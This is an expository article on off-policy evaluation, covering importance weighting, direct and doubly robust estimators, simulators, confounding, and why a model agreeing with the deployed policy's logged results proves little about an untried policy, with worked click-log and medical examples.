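# Using the Deployed Policy to Check Estimates of What Untried Policies Would Do

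## Estimating what an untried policy would do

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a decision rule would perform, using data gathered while a different rule was in force. In 2009, for example, the Yahoo! front page had one prominent slot for a story and a pool of about 20 articles to fill it from. Suppose such a site has picked stories by one rule for a month, and an engineer proposes another rule that takes the visitor's age into account. The engineer wants to know how often the same visitors would have clicked under the new rule. A live trial would answer this, but Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, point out that it takes a good deal of engineering and may annoy real users. The engineer therefore estimates the click rate from the log of the past month.

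A policy, in the vocabulary of the field, is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, given the known facts of the situation. The deployed policy is the one in force while the log was filling up, and the candidate policy is the one whose results the engineer wants to predict. A policy's value is the average outcome it would produce if it were in force, which on the news page is just the click rate. Each record in a good log has four parts: the situation x (the facts about the visitor), the action a (the article on display), the probability d(a | x) with which the deployed policy picks that article in that situation, and the outcome y (1 for a click, 0 for none). The candidate has its own probabilities, c(a | x), and its value is

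V(c) = average over situations x of Σₐ c(a | x) · E[y | x, a]

where E[y | x, a] is the expected outcome of action a in situation x.

Estimating what a candidate policy would do is difficult because the log contains only one outcome per visit. Wherever the candidate would have picked something else, the outcome is missing. If a visitor saw the football story, the log shows whether they clicked on it, but not what they would have done with the election story. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the medical example of a clinic that learns how a patient fared on the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared on the alternatives.

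Several fields worked on this problem separately. Horvitz and Thompson introduced reweighting in survey sampling in 1952, and epidemiologists, including Robins in 1986, worked out how to evaluate whole courses of treatment from observational records. Computer scientists took up the problem later through contextual bandits (one choice per situation, with feedback only on the choice made) and reinforcement learning, where each action also changes the situations that follow.

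### Importance weighting

Take two articles and 1,000 visits. The deployed policy shows the football story 80% of the time, so 800 visitors see it, and 40 of them click. The other 200 see the election story, and 16 click. The deployed policy's observed value is 56 clicks in 1,000 visits, or 5.6%. Now let the candidate show the election story 90% of the time. Importance weighting multiplies each recorded outcome by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action:

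V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = c(aᵢ | xᵢ) / d(aᵢ | xᵢ)

A record counts for more if the candidate policy would take that action more often than the deployed policy does, and for less if less often. An election record has a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a football record has a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the estimate is (16 × 4.5 + 40 × 0.125)/1,000, or 7.7%.

This is correct on average because action a appears in the log in situation x with probability d(a | x), and multiplying by c(a | x)/d(a | x) cancels the d. That leaves each action's expected outcome weighted by c(a | x), which is the definition of the candidate's value. The cancellation requires the probabilities in the denominator to be correct and above zero. The outcomes recorded for an action must also be typical of what that action would produce in that situation, a condition that fails more often than one might hope (see below).

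Importance weighting does not guarantee a precise estimate. Agarwal and Kakade (2019) show in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that the variance of the estimate grows roughly with the square of the weights. A common remedy, self-normalisation, divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n, which introduces a small bias but usually reduces the variance.

### The direct method and the doubly robust estimator

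Another option is to fill in the missing outcomes. The direct method fits a model m(x, a) that predicts the outcome of any action in any situation, then averages its predictions over the actions the candidate would take:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ c(a | xᵢ) · m(xᵢ, a)

This method uses a fitted model, m, to predict the clicks nobody observed. It uses no weights, so the estimate tends to be stable, and the analyst doesn't need to know the deployed policy's probabilities. Its accuracy depends on how well m predicts clicks for the candidate's actions. Dudík and colleagues note that the analyst usually fits m without regard to the candidate, so m may be accurate in regions the candidate seldom visits and poor in those it visits often. More data may not help. If clicks depend on age in a curved way and m is a straight line, a billion records will make the estimate very precise but won't correct the error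 caused by fitting a line.

The two methods are closely related. *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2015) examines the simplest case, where there is no situation to condition on and the model is each action's average recorded outcome. In that case, the direct method is algebraically the same as importance weighting with the observed frequency of each action in place of its true probability. In the two-article example, the frequencies match the probabilities exactly, so both methods give 7.7%.

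The doubly robust estimator puts the two together. It starts from the model's prediction and then uses the weighted records to correct the model's mistakes:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ c(a | xᵢ) · m(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the outcome model m or the action probabilities are right, provided there is overlap and there are no hidden common causes. The analyst should also fit m on separate records from those used in the correction, for instance by splitting the log in half. Otherwise, m is fitted to the same outcomes used to correct it, which can hide its errors.

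Dudík and colleagues worked out the bias of each estimator when the outcome model and the action probabilities are both somewhat wrong, as they usually are. Let Δ be the model's error for an action and ρ the action's true probability divided by the probability the analyst used. Up to sign, the direct method's bias is the average of Δ over the candidate's actions, importance weighting's is the average of (1 − ρ) times the true expected outcome, and the doubly robust estimator's is the average of (1 − ρ)Δ, a product of the two errors. If the true click rate is 8%, and for every action the model is 2 percentage points too high and ρ is 0.9, then the direct method is off by 2 points, importance weighting by 0.8 and the doubly robust estimator by 0.2.

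Their experimental results match the algebra. They took nine public classification datasets, treated each possible label as an action, and revealed only whether one randomly chosen label was correct. Because they had the full labels, they could compare the estimates with the true values. Over 500 repetitions on each dataset, the direct method with a linear model had by far the largest bias, while the other two methods had essentially none. Of those two, the doubly robust estimator had the smaller total error. The test used exact action probabilities, which favors any method that relies on them. Still, the doubly robust estimator remains well regarded, and *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) calls it "a natural default" for small samples.

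### Simulation, and decisions that follow one another

So far we have assumed that each visit is unaffected by earlier ones. In medicine or robotics, an action can change the situation in which the next decision is made. For example, a drug dose today changes the blood pressure that the doctor sees tomorrow. The value of a policy is then the expected total of the outcomes over the whole sequence, sometimes with later outcomes discounted. Importance weighting still works in principle, but the weight for a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, as in the formula in *PERRY* (2025), and this product can quickly become extreme. If the candidate is twice as likely as the deployed policy to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight of that sequence is 2²⁰, a little over a million.

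*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences. This lowers the variance, but the error can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, which is unavoidable in general according to *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022). If the analyst also assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov property), they can compare how often the two policies reach each state instead of multiplying ratios along the whole path, and the error can grow much more slowly.

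Simulation leans on the same assumption in its usual form. The probability of a sequence of states s, actions a and outcomes y factors into two kinds of terms, those that belong to the policy and those that belong to the world:

p(s₁) · Πₜ c(aₜ | sₜ) · p(yₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The analyst learns the world's terms from the log, leaves out the deployed policy, and puts the candidate in its place. A learned simulator of this kind, which predicts what happens next given the current state and an action, goes by the name of world model. Running the candidate in it J times and averaging the total outcome G of each run gives the estimate:

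V̂ = (1/J) Σⱼ Gⱼ

The analyst builds a simulator of the environment and runs the candidate policy in it. The simulator has to be right about starting states, responses to actions and, where sequences vary in length, when they end. It also has to be accurate in the states the candidate would reach, which the deployed policy may rarely have reached. A wrong response at step 3 puts the simulation in the wrong state at step 4, so small errors can compound. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, warns of "uncontrolled bias" when the model's training data come from another policy. In 2010, Li, Chu and colleagues raised the same concern about simulators and added that simulators are hard to build.

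### Overlap, effective sample size and unmeasured confounding

Overlap means that in every situation, the deployed policy sometimes takes each action the candidate might take. In symbols, wherever c(a | x) is above zero, d(a | x) must be too. A site that always shows its highest-rated article has no overlap with a candidate that would show anything else. Agarwal and Kakade show that if the two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of situations, an error proportional to that fraction is in general unavoidable, whatever the estimator. The direct method and simulation still produce estimates without overlap, but for the untried actions those estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how outcomes carry over from other actions or situations. The doubly robust estimator has the same problem, because there are no records of those actions to correct the model with.

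More often overlap exists but is thin, and a few records with very large weights dominate the estimate. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) addressed this problem in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of ad placement on the Bing search engine. They dropped records whose weight exceeded a limit, then bounded how much the dropped region could have contributed. Their method gives two intervals, one for uncertainty from having few records and one for uncertainty from poor exploration. More traffic under the same policy shrinks the first interval, but shrinking the second much requires changing how the site collects data.

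A quick measure of thin overlap is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

In the two-article example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 4,062.5, so the 1,000 visits have an effective sample size of about 246. This figure is a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula is derived through a series of approximations that carry no guarantee. The formula doesn't use outcomes, so it gives the same figure for clicks as for a rare event that the same records might estimate very badly. The figure also can't fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. A low figure is therefore a good reason to doubt an estimate, but a high one is a weaker reason to trust it.

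Unmeasured confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the action taken and the outcome. Bottou and colleagues illustrate it with an old comparison of two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% to 87%) and large stones (73% to 69%).

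If the log of those 700 patients left out the stone sizes, an analyst would predict 83% success for the candidate policy "give everyone the less invasive procedure". With the sizes recorded, weighting the two size groups by their share of all patients gives about 78% for that policy and about 83% for surgery on everyone. Every formula above would go wrong on the incomplete log, because each relies on the recorded situation to make patients comparable. Agreement between estimators would not rule out this error; *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic that does not verify the assumptions they share. Randomisation removes the problem, because if software picks articles by a known random rule that depends only on recorded facts, no hidden factor can have influenced the choice.

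### The on-policy check

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues compared 33 estimation methods in eight artificial environments and found that none was consistently the most accurate. They could measure accuracy because they could run each candidate policy 10,000 times to see its true value. Outside the laboratory, they note, even tuning an estimator's settings is impractical because there is nothing to validate it against.

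There is, however, one policy whose results are already in the log. An on-policy check applies an estimator or simulator to the deployed policy and compares its answer with what actually happened. On the two-article site, the analyst would average the outcome model's predictions over the deployed policy's own mix of articles and see whether the result comes near 5.6%. With a world model, the analyst would run the deployed policy inside it and compare the simulated outcomes with the recorded ones. A match shows that the method can reproduce a known result; what it implies for the candidate is a further question. (The terminology can trip up a reader here. Voloshin and colleagues use "on-policy value" for what they get by running the candidate itself.)

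An on-policy check resembles testing a model on held-out records, and may even use such records, but it measures something different. A held-out test scores the model's predictions one by one on records that weren't used to fit it. An on-policy check scores a policy's estimated value, usually an average, so a prediction that is too high for one visitor may offset one that is too low for another. A held-out test is also weaker evidence for a policy's outcome model than for an image classifier. Bottou and colleagues explain that a labelled photograph of a cat keeps its label whatever a new classifier outputs, so the same test set can score any classifier. A click log, however, doesn't record whether a visitor would have clicked an article that was available but not shown.

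The on-policy check also differs from an experiment on the candidate. In a randomised experiment, the site assigns a random share of visitors to the candidate and counts their clicks. This measures the candidate's value directly, but it requires building the candidate and waiting (typically a couple of months in the ad business that Bottou and colleagues describe). Li, Chu and colleagues had such evidence at Yahoo!. They used about 40 million events in which the site had shown articles at random to estimate the click rate of a different policy, which served the article with the highest estimated click rate. That policy was running live for a separate group of visitors over the same ten days in November 2009, and its estimated and live click rates were very close on each day. An on-policy check on the same log would have compared the random policy's estimated click rate with its actual clicks.

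## What agreement on the deployed policy proves

An importance-weighted estimate always passes the on-policy check. When the candidate is the deployed policy, every weight is d(aᵢ | xᵢ)/d(aᵢ | xᵢ) = 1, so the estimate equals the observed average. For the two-article site, which had 56 clicks in 1,000 visits, the estimate is 5.6%.

The check also returns 5.6% when the log is faulty. Suppose the log gives each story's probability as 50%, when the site really showed the football story 80% of the time and the election story 20%. Every weight is still 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the check passes, but the estimate for the candidate that shows the election story 90% of the time drops from 7.7% to 3.7%. In *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, London and Joachims (2022) warn that their tests for faulty logs have the same limitation. If a candidate policy matches the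 deployed one closely enough, its weights are all about 1 "regardless of whether there is a problem with the data".

The check can catch some bugs when the two probabilities come from different sources. An analyst might rerun the policy's code to get the numerator and read the denominator from the log, and a weight other than 1 would then point to a bug. But the check can still miss a lot. London and Joachims describe music services where business rules block some selections after the policy has made them, for example to keep explicit songs away from children. The code and the log would give the same wrong probability, so the weight would still be 1.

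The doubly robust estimate on the deployed policy is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ + Σₐ d(a | xᵢ) · m(xᵢ, a) − m(xᵢ, aᵢ) ]

The last two terms cancel on average, because the deployed policy drew each recorded action aᵢ with exactly the probabilities in the sum. This holds for any model m, however bad, as long as the analyst fitted it on separate records. For example, a bad model might predict a click from 90% of visitors who see the football story and from nobody who sees the election story. Its average prediction over the deployed policy's probabilities is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. Its average over the 800 football and 200 election records is also 72%, so the estimate is 5.6%. If chance had produced 790 football records instead of 800, the estimate would have been 0.9 points too high. This kind of random error shrinks as the log grows.

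So a pass tells the analyst nothing about the outcome model. It does tell them a little about the probabilities. If the log wrongly records 50% for each story, the silly model averages 45% over the recorded probabilities and 72% over the recorded actions, and the estimate comes out at about −21%, which nobody would overlook. (A perfectly accurate model would give 6.5%, which is easier to miss.)

Some estimators have the observed average built in. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, developed one for companies whose deployed policy may involve no randomness at all. In the notation used here it is

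V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ + Σₐ b(a) · (c(a | xᵢ) − d(a | xᵢ)) ]

where b(a) is the estimated gain from action a over a baseline action. For a policy with no randomness, b comes from people close to the line where the rule switches from one action to another. Narita and colleagues applied the method to coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace, and predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. That prediction depends entirely on b. An on-policy check would multiply b by zero.

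### The direct method, and models that match by construction

In the direct method, by contrast, the outcomes enter the estimate only through the fitted model, so any average error in the model becomes an error in the estimate. Comparing the estimate with the log therefore tests the model, but only for average error.

It stops being a real test if the analyst runs it on the records used to fit the model. Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. Setting the derivative with respect to the intercept to zero gives

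Σᵢ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) = 0

so the average prediction equals the average outcome. Maximising the likelihood of a logistic regression with an intercept leads to the same equation. It makes no difference whether the other variables are relevant or whether the true relationship is anything like the fitted curve. (If the deployed policy is random, the direct method averages over all the actions it might have taken, so the match is exact only up to sampling noise.)

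Insurers rely on this fact, since the prices a model sets should add up to the losses it was built on. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, traces the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn. The result covers generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, provided the model has an intercept and uses the "canonical" link for its assumed distribution (the logit for yes-or-no outcomes, for instance). Wüthrich stresses that it holds regardless of how the data were generated. With other links the totals generally don't match. The standard fix in the industry is probably to shift the intercept until they do, after which these models pass the check too.

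In *Calibration*, the medical statisticians Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call comparing average predicted risk with the overall event rate "irrelevant" on the data used to build the model, but highly relevant on outside data. In one of their examples, a model of coronary artery disease was built on 5,677 patients from 18 centres. Its predicted risks for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck were too high overall and too extreme.

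A model can pass a check on held-out records and still be no help in comparing policies. In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) fitted several models of the cost of workers' compensation claims to three quarters of a dataset and rescaled those that didn't match the training average. On the remaining quarter, where the average claim was about 13,000, the four serious models were off by between 96 and 146 on average. A "trivial" model that predicted the training average for every claim was off by only 24, the best result, even though it used no information about individual claims. If an analyst used such a model to compare policies, it would predict the same value for every one of them.

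### The error that the check leaves open

Write δ(x, a) for the outcome model's error (prediction minus truth), E_d for an average over the deployed policy's actions and E_c for an average over the candidate's. The direct method's error on the candidate, as before, is E_c[δ]. If there is overlap, reweighting turns this into an average over the deployed policy:

E_c[δ] = E_d[w · δ]

The weights average 1 under the deployed policy, so by the definition of covariance, Cov_d(w, δ) = E_d[w · δ] − E_d[δ]. Rearranging gives

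E_c[δ] = E_d[δ] + Cov_d(w, δ)

The error on the candidate is the error on the deployed policy plus the covariance of the importance weight and the model's error. The on-policy check measures only the first of these terms, E_d[δ]. The covariance is positive when the model is too optimistic about the actions that the candidate takes more often than the deployed policy does. It is zero if the model is off by the same amount everywhere, which is one reason a constant error is fairly harmless. It is likely to be positive if someone picked the candidate because the model predicted a high value for it, since choosing candidates this way favours actions the model overrates.

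Survey statisticians have a closely related identity. As *Big data, big problems* (2021) explains, Meng showed in 2018 that the error of a survey average is the product of three things: the correlation between a person's answer and whether they are in the sample, a factor √((1 − f)/f) that depends on the share f of the population sampled, and the standard deviation of the answers. This product is the same covariance, with a weight of 1/f for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. Statisticians can estimate the correlation only if they already know the population average. Bradley and colleagues could estimate it for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because official records gave the true rate, but an analyst with an untried policy has no such record.

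They can still limit the covariance. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and since w averages 1, its standard deviation is the square root of E_d[w²] − 1. So

|Cov_d(w, δ)| ≤ sd_d(δ) · √(E_d[w²] − 1)

*Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) lists this bound under the name Chapman–Robbins. The quantity under the root is the chi-square divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far apart they are. No tighter bound holds without further assumptions about δ. This follows from a formula in *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch* (2023), which expresses the divergence as the largest value, over all functions, of the squared gap between the two averages divided by the variance. The worst case is an error that increases linearly with w.

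The weights' part of the bound is easy to estimate, because E_d[w²] is roughly the number of records divided by the effective sample size. On the two-article site, this ratio is 1,000/246, or about 4.06, so the covariance can be as large as √3.06 = 1.75 times the standard deviation of δ. Over many steps this factor can grow very large, as the robot example below shows. The standard deviation of δ is harder to estimate, because each recorded outcome mixes the model's error with chance. The model's typical error on held-out records is an upper limit, but for clicks nearly all of that error is chance. At a click rate of 5.6%, it would be about 23 points even for a perfect model, which puts the bound at 40 points. The inequality is therefore more useful for explaining where errors come from than for certifying an estimate.

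All this assumes overlap. Suppose instead that a share u of the candidate's decisions are actions the deployed policy never takes in those situations. The weights then average 1 − u, and the error becomes

E_c[δ] = (1 − u) · E_d[δ] + Cov_d(w, δ) + u · (average δ over the untried actions)

In the bound on the covariance, the 1 under the root becomes (1 − u)². The records contain no direct evidence about the last term. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and untried actions make up 10% of the candidate's decisions, those actions can add an error of as much as 0.1 in either direction.

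### A model that passes and is badly wrong

An example with just two actions shows how large the covariance can get. Action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B succeeds 20% of the time. The deployed policy takes A in 90% of cases, and the candidate policy would take B in 90% of cases.

| | Truth | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Action B | 0.20 | 0.38 | +0.18 |
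| Deployed policy (90% A) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Candidate policy (90% B) | 0.23 | 0.39 | +0.16 |

The model passes the check exactly, since 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.47. Its estimate is slightly too low for A and much too high for B, but B is rare in the log, so the two errors cancel. They don't cancel under the candidate policy. The model predicts that switching would lower success by 8 points, but the true drop is 24. If B were cheaper by an amount worth 10 points of success, the analyst would wrongly recommend the switch.

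The error is as large as the bound allows. The average of δ under the deployed policy is zero and its variance is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.0036, so its standard deviation is 0.06. The weights are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for A and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for B. Their mean is 1 and their mean square is 0.9 × (1/81) + 0.1 × 81 = 8.11, so their standard deviation is √(8.11 − 1) = 2.67. The bound is the product of the two standard deviations, 0.06 × 2.67 = 0.16. With two actions and no differences between situations, w and δ take only two values each, so they are perfectly correlated and the error always equals the bound. With more actions or more kinds of situation, the correlation is usually weaker.

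Models like this are also common. Analysts often fit regressions with a penalty that shrinks estimated differences towards zero, to avoid overreacting to small samples, and they usually leave the intercept unpenalised. The true difference between A and B is 0.30. If the penalty shrinks the estimated difference to 0.10 while the intercept keeps the average at 0.47, the estimates are exactly 0.48 and 0.38. The shrinkage makes these estimates wrong, but the model is guaranteed to pass the check because the intercept is free to match the average.

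Any other model whose predictions satisfy 0.9 · m(A) + 0.1 · m(B) = 0.47 also passes. If m(B) is 0, m(A) must be 0.522, and the predicted value of the candidate is about 0.05. If m(B) is 1, m(A) must be 0.411, and the predicted value is about 0.94. A model can therefore match the deployed policy's result perfectly and still predict almost any value for this candidate.

### An unrecorded cause

Comparing success rates for each action would have revealed that model's error, because B succeeded 20% of the time in the log and the model predicts 38%. This comparison can also miss errors caused by unmeasured confounding.

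Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a mild illness and half have a severe one. The treatment has no effect, so 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones recover whether or not they receive it. Doctors treat 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. They can see how ill each patient is, but they don't record it.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 patients, 320 recover | 100 patients, 80 recover |
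| Severe | 100 patients, 20 recover | 400 patients, 80 recover |
| What the log contains | 500 patients, 340 recover (68%) | 500 patients, 160 recover (32%) |

The candidate policy is to treat everyone. Its true value is 50%, because half the patients have mild cases and the treatment changes nothing. An analyst using the log would predict 68%.

Every check on the log passes. A model that predicts 68% for treated patients and 32% for untreated ones exactly matches the observed average in each arm and the overall average of 50%. Half of all patients received the treatment, so "treat everyone" gives a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 to each treated patient and 0 to the rest. The mean weight is 1, as it should be. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator both give 68%. Held-out patients from the same hospital would show the same pattern.

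The covariance identity still works in this example if δ measures the model's error against the true rate, which is 50% with or without treatment. Then δ is +18 points for treatment and −18 points for no treatment, its average under the deployed policy is zero, and the covariance is 18 points. Unlike in the example with A and B, δ can't be seen in the log here, even by looking at each action separately.

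No cleverer check on these records would help, because a different hospital could have produced the same log. At a hypothetical second hospital, all patients are equally ill, doctors treat half of them at random, and the treatment really does raise recovery from 32% to 68%. Its log would have the same four counts: 340 treated patients who recovered, 160 treated patients who didn't, 160 untreated patients who recovered and 340 who didn't. Treating everyone would give 68% recovery there and 50% at the original hospital. Any calculation that uses only the log must give both hospitals the same answer, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. Telling them apart requires information from outside the log, such as a record of severity or knowledge of how the doctors chose whom to treat. The sepsis cases below cover a general theorem that observational data cannot certify a simulator, and the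 worst-case bounds that remain possible.

### Failed checks, and finer ones

A failed check is more informative than a passed one if the gap is too large to be due to chance. For importance weighting, such a gap means there is a bug or the probabilities are inconsistent. For the direct method on held-out records, it means the model's average error on the deployed policy isn't zero, so the model is wrong somewhere or the world has changed since the analyst fitted it. As Fissler and colleagues note, failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't establish it, and a small log makes errors harder to detect. With 1,000 visits and a click rate of 5.6%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the check could easily miss an average error of 1 point, nearly a fifth of the click rate.

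Failing the check doesn't prove that the estimate for the candidate is bad. Suppose a model predicts 0.40 for action A, which is 10 points too low, and 0.20 for action B, which is exactly right. For the deployed policy it predicts 0.38 when the truth is 0.47, so it clearly fails. For the candidate, which mostly takes B, it predicts 0.22 when the truth is 0.23. Or suppose a model's predictions are 5 points too high for both actions. It fails by 5 points, but it predicts the difference between the two policies exactly, and often the analyst needs only that difference.

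If a model fails the check, rescaling it until it passes removes the average error but can leave the covariance as large as before. Passing the check is then no longer evidence for the model, because the rescaling guarantees a match.

Checking within subgroups and actions gets at the covariance itself. If the model's average error within each action is at most 2 points, then no candidate that merely changes the mix of actions, in the same way for everyone, can have an error above 2 points. The general version uses weighted errors. For any function g of the situation and the action, the analyst can average g(xᵢ, aᵢ) · (m(xᵢ, aᵢ) − yᵢ) over held-out records. Setting g to 1 everywhere gives the ordinary on-policy check, and setting it to 1 for a single group and 0 elsewhere gives a subgroup check. If g is the importance weight w, the average estimates E_d[w · δ], which is the error on the candidate.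 (The doubly robust estimator subtracts exactly this quantity.)

In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for predictions applied to a new population. If a model's errors average close to zero when weighted by each function in some class, its average prediction will be nearly right in any new population whose weights belong to that class. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) has a similar theorem for weights that the class can approximate well. The same algebra applies to policies if we treat the action as part of the situation.

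Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 15-year death rates by fitting models to one US health survey and predicting the rates in another with a different mix of people. An ordinary random forest (an average of many decision trees) was off by only 1.1 points overall in the second survey, but its estimate for 18- to 24-year-olds was 6 points too high, when the true rate was 2.2%. Correcting the forest's weighted errors in the first survey reduced the overall error in the second to 0.5 points and the error for the youngest group to 1.8, but raised the error for people over 75 from 0.5 points to 2.2. In a separate experiment on voting, a model corrected with decision trees did well when trees also described the difference between the populations, and considerably worse when a logistic curve described it. An analyst has to guess which errors will matter for the candidate policy before choosing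 what to check.

Even a crude split of the data can reveal errors that cancel in the total. The trivial model of compensation claims had an overall error of only −24, which was the sum of −934 from women's claims and +910 from men's. Splitting can also reveal errors in importance weights. London and Joachims give an example in which the log records probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for three actions whose true probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. For a candidate that picks among the three with equal probability, the mean weight is exactly 1, as it would be if the logged probabilities were correct. For candidates that always pick the first, second or third action, the mean weights are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which reveals the errors in the first two probabilities.

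Finer checks need more data. In a log of 1,000 records of A and B, about 100 would be of B, and B's observed success rate would have a standard error of 4 points. That is precise enough to catch an error of 18 points but not one of 5. Splitting B's records by age and sex would make the standard errors larger. Subgroup checks also need held-out records, because a logistic regression with a separate term for each action matches each action's average in its training data by construction. The guarantee from Kim and colleagues also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same expected outcome in both populations, but the characteristic that matters among the 1,000 patients is whether a case is mild or severe, which nobody recorded.

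## Click and advertising logs: are the recorded probabilities right?

Importance weighting divides by the recorded probability, so any mistake in that number carries over into the estimate. The on-policy check can't detect the mistake, because on the deployed policy every weight is 1. Mistakes matter most for rare actions. If a site shows a story to 2% of visitors but the log records 1%, each click on that story gets twice the weight it should. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, call verifying the probabilities one of the most critical steps in their work. They found that verification was sometimes hard even for a system meant to choose uniformly at random.

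A common fault is that software blocks some of the policy's choices while the log keeps the original probabilities. Besides the filters for explicit songs, London and Joachims mention rules that stop a music service from recommending the same artist several times in a row. Some policies also never show certain items in certain situations, so overlap fails even if every recorded probability is right. Records can also be lost on the way to the log, which distorts the mix of logged actions if records of some actions are lost more often than others.

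Large advertising systems may have no probability to record. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, describe how auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules at Meta come between the ranking model and the ad a person sees. They use the direct method instead, and in training they give more weight to logged ads that the candidate policies would be likely to show. If too many of a candidate's ads have little support in the log, their rule is to test that candidate live.

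### The average-weight test

If the recorded probabilities are right and there is overlap, the importance weights average 1 for any candidate, because the deployed policy's probabilities cancel and the candidate's own probabilities sum to 1. If the log has p(a | x) where the true probability is d(a | x), the average becomes

average over situations x of Σₐ c(a | x) · d(a | x) / p(a | x)

Since a candidate close to the deployed policy would pass regardless, London and Joachims test with artificial candidates that nobody means to deploy:

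1. Choose a test candidate, either one that picks uniformly among all items or one that always picks a given item.
2. For each record, divide the test candidate's probability of the recorded action by the recorded probability, and average the results.
3. Redraw the log at random, with replacement, 1,000 times to get a 99% interval for the average.
4. Reject the log if the interval excludes 1. With the "always pick" candidates, repeat this for every item and reject the log if any of them fails.

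The faulty two-article log records a probability of 50% for each story, but the site showed football 80% of the time. The uniform candidate gives every record a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the average is 1 and the log passes. "Always football" gives the 800 football records a weight of 2 and the rest 0, for an average of 1.6, and "always election" averages 0.4, so the log fails with both of these candidates.

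London and Joachims prove that the tests work, on average, for two faults. One is that the deployed policy can't show some items in some situations. If it can show at most B of K items in an average situation, the uniform candidate's average weight is at most B/K, because each item the policy can show contributes 1/K and the others contribute nothing. For example, if there are ten songs and one of them can't appear on half the visits, the average weight is 0.95.

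The other result covers filters. Suppose a filter blocks m items in a share ε of situations, the remaining items keep their relative probabilities, and the log still has the probabilities from before the filter. Then "always pick" averages at most 1 − ε for a blocked item, and for any other item at least

1 + ε · m / (1/κ − m)

where κ is the smallest recorded probability. For example, if a service picks among ten songs equally and a filter blocks one of them for 20% of listeners, the blocked song averages 0.8 and each of the others 1.022. The uniform candidate averages exactly 1 here, because the nine small excesses cancel the one large shortfall. That is why the guarantee for filters covers only the "always pick" candidates.

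Correct data give an average of 1, but London and Joachims acknowledge that incorrect data can too. Testing with the uniform candidate does not detect the error in their three-action example above, and testing with "always pick" candidates can also fail when errors cancel across situations. *Handling Confounding for Realistic Off Policy Evaluation* gives a six-record example in which each action's probability depends on a feature z, as does the candidate's choice. The candidate's true value is 6/6, but estimating the probabilities without z gives 1/2 for every record and a value of 8/6. Because each action appears in three of the six records, the uniform candidate and both "always pick" candidates still average exactly 1. Only a test candidate that depends on z would reveal the error.

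### False alarms and misses

With n records and a fixed tolerance τ around 1, London and Joachims bound the chance of rejecting a good log by exp(−2κ²K²τ²n) for the uniform candidate and by 2K · exp(−2κ²τ²n) for the "always pick" candidates. The bounds on failing to detect a fault are exp(−2κ²(K − B − τK)²n) for missing items and exp(−2κ²(max{ε, εη} − τ)²n) for filters, where η = m/(1/κ − m). All four bounds fall exponentially as the log grows, but they can still be too loose to be useful. In the synthetic experiment below, κ is about 0.034. With 100,000 records and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound on rejecting a good log is practically zero for the uniform candidate but about 1.9 for "always pick", which doesn't constrain the probability because it exceeds 1. The bounds also depend on quantities the analyst usually doesn't know, so London and Joachims recommend intervals computed from the data.

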